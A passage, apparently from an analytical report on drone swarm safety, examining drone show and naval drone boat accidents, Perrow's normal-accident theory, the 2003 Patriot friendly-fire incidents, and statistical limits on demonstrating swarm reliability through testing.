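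The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence. The answer was "terrified", and the drones launched about a minute later. It is unclear from the transcript whether the answer was a joke. The ATSB concluded that pressure and a heavy workload had contributed to the decision. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. That record probably made failure seem unlikely, but it was poor evidence of how the drones would perform in stronger winds than they had faced before.

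### No safe way to stop

Operators usually order a drone with a serious fault to return home. Ordering all 500 home at once would probably have caused many collisions. The drones could not detect one another, and the command would have taken them off the paths that planners had checked, at an unplanned moment, and sent them all towards the same patch of wharf.

The pilot's other options also had serious drawbacks:

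| Command | What each drone does | Problem for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays at its position and height | Fails if the wind is too strong for the motors |
| Return to launch | Flies back to the wharf | Likely to cause many collisions |
| Land | Descends where it is | Ends in the water, with other drones possibly underneath |
| Cut motors | Falls immediately | The same, but without any control of the fall |

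The company's manual listed a return command to all drones as one way to land the group in other emergencies, such as a fire on the ground. A pilot who sent that command could have made a small emergency much worse.

At Docklands, the pilot ordered a hold and then tried to bring back the drones with the most serious faults individually. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but ten drones were showing one within half a minute of the first. Handling drones one at a time would not have worked even with perfect radio contact, because at five seconds each, 400 drones would take 33 minutes, about twice as long as their batteries were designed to last in a show.

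In its two safety recommendations, the ATSB asked for the wind alarm and asked the company to make sure that pilots understand software changes. Neither provides a way to stop a group safely in mid-flight, which would require changes to the drones or their software. The company also added points during the launch at which the crew can still call the show off. This helps because the drones at Docklands were already out of position before they left the wharf.

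### What the company and the regulator had assessed

Two months earlier, Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had given the company a one-year approval to fly multi-drone shows anywhere in Australia. Among other conditions, the company had to follow its own manual, use drones with a failsafe for a lost radio link, and keep the public a set distance away. The regulator therefore approved the company's pilots and procedures, and the company assessed each site itself.

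The company's assessment for Docklands listed drones falling into the water as a hazard. Its precautions were mostly battery management and inspections, with divers on hand to retrieve whatever fell in. This was a reasonable plan for losing a few defective drones, but it did little about a wind that could bring down most of the group.

The distance from the public had a similar weakness. The company's formula assumed a drone flying at top speed with a tailwind no stronger than the drone's limit. For a show 122 m high, this gave a distance of 70 m. The pilot had left only about 47 to 54 m, and had also raised the show above its permitted height. The ATSB found that these breaches did not contribute to the accident, although they put bystanders at greater risk. But in the wind that the drones actually met, the distance needed was more than 100 m, so following the rules would still have left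 too little space.

The same strong wind can therefore cause a loss of control and make the safety distance inadequate. A risk assessment that treats these two failures as independent will greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose that a drone goes out of control in one show in 1,000, and that one runaway drone in 100 gets past the safety distance. Multiplying the two gives one escape in 100,000 shows. But if strong wind causes nearly every loss of control and also carries the drones farther, the actual rate could be close to one in 1,000.

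### Orlando, 21 December 2024

This kind of accident can also happen in light wind. In Orlando, Florida, 500 show drones took off on a clear night in a wind of about 3 m/s. Several collided soon after takeoff, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

The problems began with the show's centre point, the reference position for all the flight paths. Someone had entered it about 5 m from the intended spot, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television station's account of the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong paths, and some paths crossed during take-off. When the crew later adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment put the show about 18 m closer to the spectators. The NTSB gave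 the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site.

The collisions at take-off were close to an interaction failure, but the immediate cause was wrong data, not an unexpected reaction by the drones. The accident also shows that checking flight paths against one another before take-off only protects drones that then fly those paths. An army using a central planner has the same problem if its drones start in the wrong places or one of them misses an update.

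The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others continue. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* explains that pausing the show would have taken several steps and that the pilot thought it safer for the audience to let the remaining drones finish. Those drones finished the show and landed without further trouble. The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute, so stopping the others afterwards would probably not have helped him. The pilot later told investigators that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have prevented the accident.

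In a British show with 540 drones, the fault stayed in one drone. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, caused an error in that drone's estimate of its height. The drone's software calculated that it was descending, so it climbed, left the formation and reached 196 m. Its motors then cut out automatically because it had crossed the boundary of its permitted area, and it came down 50 m outside the zone that the organisers had kept clear.

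The other drones continued on their own paths. In a swarm, the false height might have misled them too, as false positions did in the simulations by Yao and colleagues. So a swarm may handle one bad sensor worse than light shows suggest.

### Sydney, 25 May 2026

Three years after Docklands, another Australian show lost 89 drones over Sydney's Darling Harbour. The show used around 1,000 drones, according to SBS News. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) says that 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk. No injuries were reported. The organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows and replaced them with fireworks.

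Investigators have not yet published a cause. In its latest available notice, from the end of May, the ATSB (2026) was still collecting evidence and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. It classifies the accident partly under data-link problems, but this does not establish that they caused it.

Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, quotes the operator, Skymagic, as blaming the failure on an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off. Skymagic says this made some drones' position data less accurate, which triggered their automatic landing procedure. If so, this was another common-mode failure, and the drones fell into the harbour because the landing procedure worked as designed while they were over water. That would not explain why about nine in ten drones kept flying over the same harbour. The interference may have been local, or some drones may have been more sensitive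 to it.

A witness described "cascading failures", but from the shore, a failure that spreads from one vehicle to the next looks much like several vehicles failing from a shared cause. Investigators could determine which happened if they recover enough telemetry.

People also disagree about where the drones fell. Skymagic says none left the show's safety boundary, and the festival says that, to its knowledge, none landed outside the exclusion zone. The witness told the broadcaster ABC that the drones looked well outside their flying area and that one came down within metres of people. Both accounts could be partly right if people were standing close to the boundary.

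The Boing Boing blog post *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm* reports that the pilots stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place, and then brought the unaffected ones back. A blog post is weaker evidence than an investigation, but it suggests that the hold command can work well when the motors are strong enough for the wind and the remaining drones know where they are. At Docklands the motors were too weak for the wind, and at Orlando the pilot judged it safer not to stop the show. The right response therefore depends on the cause, which a pilot may have only seconds to work out.

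### Drone boats in US Navy tests, 2025

Military accidents involve vehicles much closer to a swarm, but the evidence is thinner. Reuters described two accidents with uncrewed boats in an August 2025 article, which TRT World and Taiwan News republished. The boats came from a programme that aims to build a fleet that can move in swarms without human command.

The more dramatic accident happened off California in July. One boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat struck its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) reports that the second boat hit a wave just before the collision and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. It may never have detected the stalled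 boat, or may have detected it too late to turn, but the video isn't enough to tell.

A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. This accident involved only one autonomous vehicle, so it is evidence about the risk to people working near such boats, not about group behaviour.

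The only public explanation of either accident comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of them, who attributed both to a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The onboard system controls a boat's engine and rudder, while the external software decides where the boat should go. If a stop command is lost between the two, the boat might keep its last throttle setting, even though each program would pass its own tests. Reuters does not say which breakdown occurred in which accident.

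If the explanation is right, it matters for the Pentagon's orchestrator software, which will need many more such connections. Testing each boat and the control software separately could miss this kind of fault.

After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the pause. L3Harris, which supplies autonomy software for some of the boats, said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause or the accidents. The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish that L3Harris's software was at fault.

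Another Navy test, in May 2025, looks more like Docklands. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about 30 drone boats rejected their commands and automatically went idle. All relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report, Navy personnel complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military.

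Idling is sensible for a single boat whose commands are no longer reliable, because it stays afloat and someone can collect it later. But thirty idle boats are a much bigger obstacle, and the July collision shows the danger if some vehicles stop while others keep moving at speed.

It is unclear whether the boats in any of these tests were adjusting to one another when the problems occurred. The May failure may have been a shared software fault, and the July collision may have been an ordinary failure to avoid an obstacle. Neither is a documented case of coordinating machines making a harmful decision that their designers had not foreseen. The lack of such a case here is only weak evidence that swarms avoid such decisions, because incidents can go unreported. Nobody outside the programme knew about the July collision until Reuters obtained the videos, and its sources described it as one of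 a series of setbacks.

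## Are such accidents bound to happen?

In hindsight, a wind alarm might have prevented the accident at Docklands, and a few more minutes with a checklist might have prevented the one in Orlando. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought this kind of hindsight is misleading for some technologies. Engineers can remove each cause once they know about it, but a system with enough hidden connections will sooner or later fail in a way nobody foresaw. He called such failures normal accidents because they follow from the design of the system, even though they may be very rare.

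### Complexity and tight coupling

In a 1984 book, Perrow argued that normal accidents are to be expected in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, with little slack for anyone to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetabling mistake can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, since a breach floods the valley at once, but it is also fairly simple, and engineers have a good idea of how dams fail.

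The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre (2016) describes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

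Each fault was minor, but the plant was so complex that the operators could not tell which faults had combined. It was also tightly coupled, so the reactor kept overheating while they tried to find out. Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each one, like the relief valve that stuck open, is another part that can fail or mislead operators.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding summarises in *Machine Failing* (2024). Tight coupling calls for central control, because someone has to stop small mishaps before they spread, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand their part of the system. A swarm has a version of this problem, because the operator can order the whole group to stop but sees only a summary, while each drone has detailed data about its own surroundings and little else.

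### Safe behaviour with an unknown boundary

Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons. He argues that a weapon may behave safely and predictably in most conditions, but nobody can check its behaviour in all of them, so its users may not know where the safe conditions end. He therefore rejects the common complaint that such weapons are simply unpredictable. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it, and no number of flights over the American mainland would have exposed the fault.

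The F-22s also failed together, and Scharre considers this a serious difference between software and people. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, but thousands of copies of a program may well do so. Requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling, because a faulty system then needs that person's approval before every strike. Without such a person, Scharre argues, a military should accept the risk only if it has a very strong need for the weapon.

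### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations and attribute their record to how people work together. As Ding describes the theory, members defer to whoever knows most about a problem, study small failures before they become large ones, and shift authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. If an organisation can shift authority like this, it has a practical answer to the conflict Perrow described over who should be in charge. On the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, a standard example, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing that officers have planned.

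Scharre quotes an admiral's testimony to Congress that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13 submarines in the next 40 years, but it lost only one, the USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

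Some of that improvement probably came from better submarines. But Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a far higher accident rate, which suggests that organisation matters too, although the boats also differ in design. Ding cautions that many of the military operations these researchers studied, such as carrier flights outside combat, protected safety from competing goals, which a unit under attack cannot do.

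Swarm units would find it hard to build the same kind of experience. A submarine stays in service for decades, while a swarm's software may change every few weeks, and each change can make part of the crew's knowledge out of date. At Docklands, neither pilot knew that an update had added a wind reading to the screen. An army can keep a swarm crew together in peacetime, but in a long war it will have to replace people quickly. Crews may also have very little time to intervene. In the Maryland demonstration, the drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, which takes ten seconds at 20 m/s.

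Swarm operators can practise on real failures more easily than submarine crews can. An army can afford to crash small drones by the dozen and jam their radios in training, while no navy would sink a submarine to train its crew. That practice could make up for some of the missing years of experience, at least for failures that can happen on a training range.

### Decisions made years before the accident

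Ding thinks both theories concentrate on how armed forces use software and neglect how officials buy it and contractors write it. Much American military software follows a waterfall model. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it give feedback only near the end, when large changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays and leave some hazards undiscovered, and users may find other faults too late to fix them.

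In one of his examples, a Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. The system's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Perrow's theory does not fit this accident well, because people understood the cause. Better crew discipline would not have repaired the code.

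Ding's main evidence is four longer cases:

- In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive heights themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers objected that there was little space on the screen and that operators might get too much information.
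- In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war.
- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station controlled the steering and propellers on a new touch-screen system. The captain often ran it in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions, and this removed built-in safeguards.
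- In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an Air Force software team called Kessel Run kept its flight-planning tool working through a surge in traffic. It made several fixes within 12 hours, using feedback from the people planning the flights.

The McCain case counts against a simple version of high-reliability theory, which treats experienced operators' freedom to depart from procedure as a source of safety. But four American cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk. Ding would also need to look at waterfall projects that had no accidents and flexible projects that failed. He acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission and that a software failure there would have had different consequences.

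His remedy may also create problems for swarms. Test events such as Swarm Forge's Crucibles could provide the early feedback he wants. But if developers then change the software every month, the crew has to keep relearning it, and earlier trials provide weaker evidence about the version the crew will use.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software, and fires interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at and destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after it locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

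The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the clearest account of any of these incidents. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

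The inquiry found many contributing problems. The software's criteria covered many missiles from around the world, so they were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

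American investigators found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, they concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Accounts conflict on how the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that a command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Scharre's version, the battery had picked up a false missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operators switched the battery to "ready" without realising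 or remembering that it would then fire by itself, and its missile hit the F/A-18 for reasons that remain unclear.

Ding describes a possible source of false tracks, which the physicist Theodore Postol proposed and called an informed guess. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could make a missile appear where there was none. If Postol is right, the failure came from interactions between working radars, and a second battery's report of the same missile was not independent confirmation.

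Each theory explains some of these problems better than others:

| What went wrong | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF failed unnoticed while the battery lacked codes and communications equipment | Perrow: small, separate faults combined |
| Neighbouring radars may have created a false missile track | Perrow: an unplanned interaction |
| The crew had trained to trust the system and not to spot false alarms | High-reliability theory |
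| The software's missile criteria were too broad for Iraq | Ding |
| Exercises had revealed poor IFF performance, but nobody fixed it | Ding and high-reliability theory |

Perrow's theory is weakest where people already knew about the danger. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that the board was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix. Ding notes that operational tests had also shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles. UPI (2003) reported that the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home. The Army could have removed several of the faults that destroyed the Tornado, even though nobody could have predicted their exact combination.

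Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have helped much, because they had so little time and information. The British inquiry suggests otherwise for the Tornado, since even a short delay in firing would probably have saved it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and only a crew that had practised with false alarms would have had much reason to risk it. Ding's theory does not explain the fault in the Tornado or the missing communications equipment, neither of which came from the Patriot's software.

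The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so these incidents cannot prove one theory right and the others wrong. Even so, they show that fixing the software, retraining the crews and planning safer flight routes would each have removed a different part of the risk.

Scharre writes that the Army has since corrected the Patriot's problems. Other air defences still make similar mistakes. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that a US Navy cruiser apparently shot down an American F/A-18 by mistake over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both pilots ejected safely.

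### Is a swarm complex and tightly coupled?

Swarms are usually complex in Perrow's sense, though less so if the drones stay far apart. A mixed fleet from several manufacturers is probably the hardest case.

How tightly a swarm is coupled depends on what goes wrong. A swarm can usually carry on after losing one drone, whereas a reactor cannot do without its cooling system. Suppose that a mission starts with 20 drones and needs at least 15, and that each has an independent 5% chance of breaking down. The chance of losing six or more is only about 1 in 3,000. Suppose also that all the drones carry the same software, which has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on every drone at once. That shared fault is about 30 times as likely to end the mission as separate breakdowns are, and adding more drones with the same software would not help.

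Spare drones also don't protect against attacking the wrong target, and they can make the outcome worse. If a drone misses, Russia's V2U is supposed to let the next one in the queue take over its target. This makes an attack on an enemy vehicle more reliable, but if the first drone has mistaken an ambulance for an enemy vehicle, the same rule may send a second drone to attack the ambulance. Fast reactions tighten the coupling further, because the second drone may arrive before an operator has understood what the first was attacking.

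A dense, armed swarm that runs identical software and selects its own targets fits Perrow's description of a dangerous system well, while an unarmed swarm searching the open sea with wide gaps between its drones hardly fits it. Requiring a person to approve each target would loosen the coupling, but only if that person has enough time and information to refuse.

### What "inevitable" leaves open

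If a system has a fixed probability $p$ of a serious accident on each mission, the probability of at least one accident in $n$ independent missions is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For any $p$ above zero, the chance of at least one accident approaches 100% as the number of missions grows. In this sense accidents are inevitable, but the first one could come next month, or the army could retire the swarm before one happens.

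Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Over 1,000 flights, at least one loss would be almost certain by the engineers' figure but would have only about a 1% chance by the managers'. Both groups could have agreed that an accident was bound to happen eventually. Perrow's theory could not have settled their disagreement, because the hidden interactions that make accidents possible also make their frequency hard to predict. The engineers were probably closer, since NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the first.

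The number of chances for an error can also be much larger than the number of missions. Of the Patriots' 11 engagements in Iraq, two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. But there were 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 batteries, so the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two million sightings, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shooting, would lead to two shootings on average. A swarm of 50 drones that each inspect 20 vehicles likewise has 1,000 chances per mission to pick the wrong one.

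High-reliability theorists would object to the formula's assumption that $p$ never changes. Suppose that the chance of an accident is 1% in the first year and halves every year as the army learns. The yearly chances then add up to 2%, so the army will probably never have the accident, however long it uses the swarm. But new software, new vehicles or a new enemy tactic could raise the chance again before the army has learned much.

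Knowing that an accident is nearly certain is not enough to decide whether to use a swarm. Perrow recommended weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and abandoning only some systems. An army that is sure to lose a few cheap drones in collisions can budget for the losses. If it expects the swarm to hit friendly troops eventually, it has to consider how much harm the swarm could do before anyone stops it, and how often artillery or crewed aircraft would hit friendly troops.

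## How much do trials and combat use tell us about the risk?

To compare a swarm with artillery, an army needs to know roughly how often the swarm fails. It can fly the swarm many times and count the failures, which works well for failures that happen every few dozen flights. For rarer failures, a swarm with a perfect record could still have a failure rate that no commander would accept. It is also easy to overestimate how much evidence the flights provide when each one involves many drones.

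### What a run of clean flights shows

Suppose that a swarm fails on a fraction $p$ of its flights and that the flights are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the probability of a failure on another. The probability of $n$ flights without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1%, the probability of 300 flights without a failure would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, and it would be lower for any higher $p$. Testers who see 300 flights without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, and 1% is called the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

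To find the bound for any number of clean flights, set $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is poor for very short runs, so this table uses the exact formula:

| Flights without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
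| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean flights, the true rate may be 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, and the flights alone give little evidence of which. Failures during the trials raise the bound, to about 1.6% with one failure in 300 flights and about 2.1% with two.

The bound also depends on the confidence level chosen. *Driving to Safety*, a report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the same 300 clean flights give a bound of 0.23% instead of 1%. A seller could honestly quote either figure, and a minister who saw only the lower one would think the swarm had passed a much harder test.

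### Why 500 drones are not 500 trials

Drones in a swarm share the same wind, software and radio interference, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A flight of 500 drones therefore provides less evidence than 500 independent trials. The correlation $r$ measures how strongly the drones' outcomes are linked. It is 0 if one drone's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing, and 1 if they all survive or all fail together.

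When $m$ outcomes are independent, the variance of their average is $m$ times smaller than that of a single outcome. When every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is larger than in the independent case by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. The effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

| Drones in the flight | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
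|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 34 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 83 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, 500 drones provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 10 here. Using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives a rough guide rather than an exact bound.

Testers also have to know $r$, which they can estimate only from flights in which some drones failed. Until they have better evidence, the cautious choice is to count each group flight as one trial. For failures of the whole group, such as a formation breaking up, that count is correct whatever the value of $r$.

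The Docklands show illustrates how wrong it can be to assume that drones fail independently, because the wind raised the chance of failure for all of them at once. If each of the 500 drones had had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the expected loss would have been five drones. There are about $10^{89}$ ways to choose which 427 drones are lost, and each has a probability of about $10^{-854}$, so the probability of losing 427 would have been about 1 in $10^{765}$. An independent 85% chance of failure for each drone would explain the loss, but the pilot had flown more than 30 earlier shows without an incident, so the chance could not always have been that high.

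An average loss rate can hide the correlation between drone failures. Suppose an operator loses 85% of its drones in one show out of 85 and none in the others. The average loss is 1% per show, the same as if each drone had a 1% chance of failing independently. But the correlation between failures in the same show is about 0.85, so a show with 500 drones counts as little more than one independent trial.

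Thirty failure-free shows with 500 drones each would amount to 15,000 drone flights. Treating the flights as independent gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000 flights, while counting each show as one trial gives a bound of about 1 in 10 shows.

Group flights can be correlated with one another too. If a team flies five times a day for 12 days, and the flights on any one day have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the weather, its 60 flights provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Even if none of the 60 failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, instead of the 5% limit for 60 independent flights. The team would learn more by spreading the flights over different seasons and sites.

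### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Since computers began to fly airliners, safety engineers have argued about how much testing can tell them about risk. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. They calculate that testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

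Testing still takes too long even if faults are repaired as they appear. Frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one by one, and assumed that the failure rate would keep falling at the same pace. For one program, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years.

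Much less reliable software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

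Kalra and Paddock reach similar conclusions about cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people die on the road per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating their death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

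An army doesn't usually need anything like one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that protect against faults. If an army would accept a collision on one group flight in 1,000, it needs 3,000 flights without a collision. Three swarms each flying five times a day could complete them in 200 days. This is expensive but possible, and easier than with crewed aircraft because drones are cheap.

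Unintended engagements are much harder to rule out. If a swarm has 1,000 chances per mission to pick a wrong target, and the army will accept one wrong choice per 1,000 missions, the software may make a mistake on only one vehicle in a million. To show that it meets this limit, testers would need three million independent inspections without a mistake. They could run the software on stored pictures, but fifty pictures of one tractor are not fifty independent inspections, just as fifty drones flying in the same wind are not fifty independent trials.

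Despite these limits, Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, those who only follow a standard may miss ways to reduce the risk. Standards differ on whether to rely on such numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability because their results do not deserve confidence, while another, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. British nuclear guidance took a middle course, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate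 also needed other safeguards. One in 10,000 is about the lowest rate that a determined tester could demonstrate, since it takes 30,000 trials.

### Can earlier evidence reduce the number of trials?

A Bayesian analysis includes what people knew before the first flight, which the rule of three leaves out. The analyst uses earlier evidence to assign probabilities to possible failure rates, then updates them with the trial results. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence counts as $b$ extra clean flights, so the 95% bound on the failure rate after $n$ new clean flights is about $3/(b+n)$. If an army needs to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and its earlier evidence counts as 20,000 clean flights, it needs only 10,000 more.

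Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach, but they also show how little it can do alone. They describe prior belief about the failure rate with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$P = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

In this analysis, an observer with no prior knowledge has $a=1$ and $b=0$, and would give a program that has run 1,000 hours without failing only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must already believe before testing that the program has roughly that chance. The conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior belief, not from the test.

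So the argument depends on what could justify a strong prior belief. A developer might cite its earlier products. If it has built nine swarms and all of them met their safety target, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, that the tenth will too. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the tenth swarm resembles the other nine in every way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

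Prior knowledge is more useful when engineers suspect a particular fault. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the swarm has a timing flaw, and that the flaw would make it fail on one flight in 20. After 60 flights without a failure, the chance that the flaw exists drops to about 0.5%. If the flaw would cause only one failure in 1,000 flights, the same 60 flights reduce the chance from 10% to just 9.5%. A short series of trials can therefore nearly rule out a suspected fault that would often cause failures, but provides almost no evidence about one that would rarely cause them.

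Much prior evidence is somebody's judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that such judgement will remain necessary because we can rarely be certain that a system is safe, and they look for cautious ways to use it. For example, an expert might be 99% sure that a swarm fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights. The most pessimistic reading of the remaining 1% is that the swarm is certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next flight could then be as high as about 1 in 100, with the expert's doubt contributing about a hundred times as much as the 1 in 10,000 failure rate.

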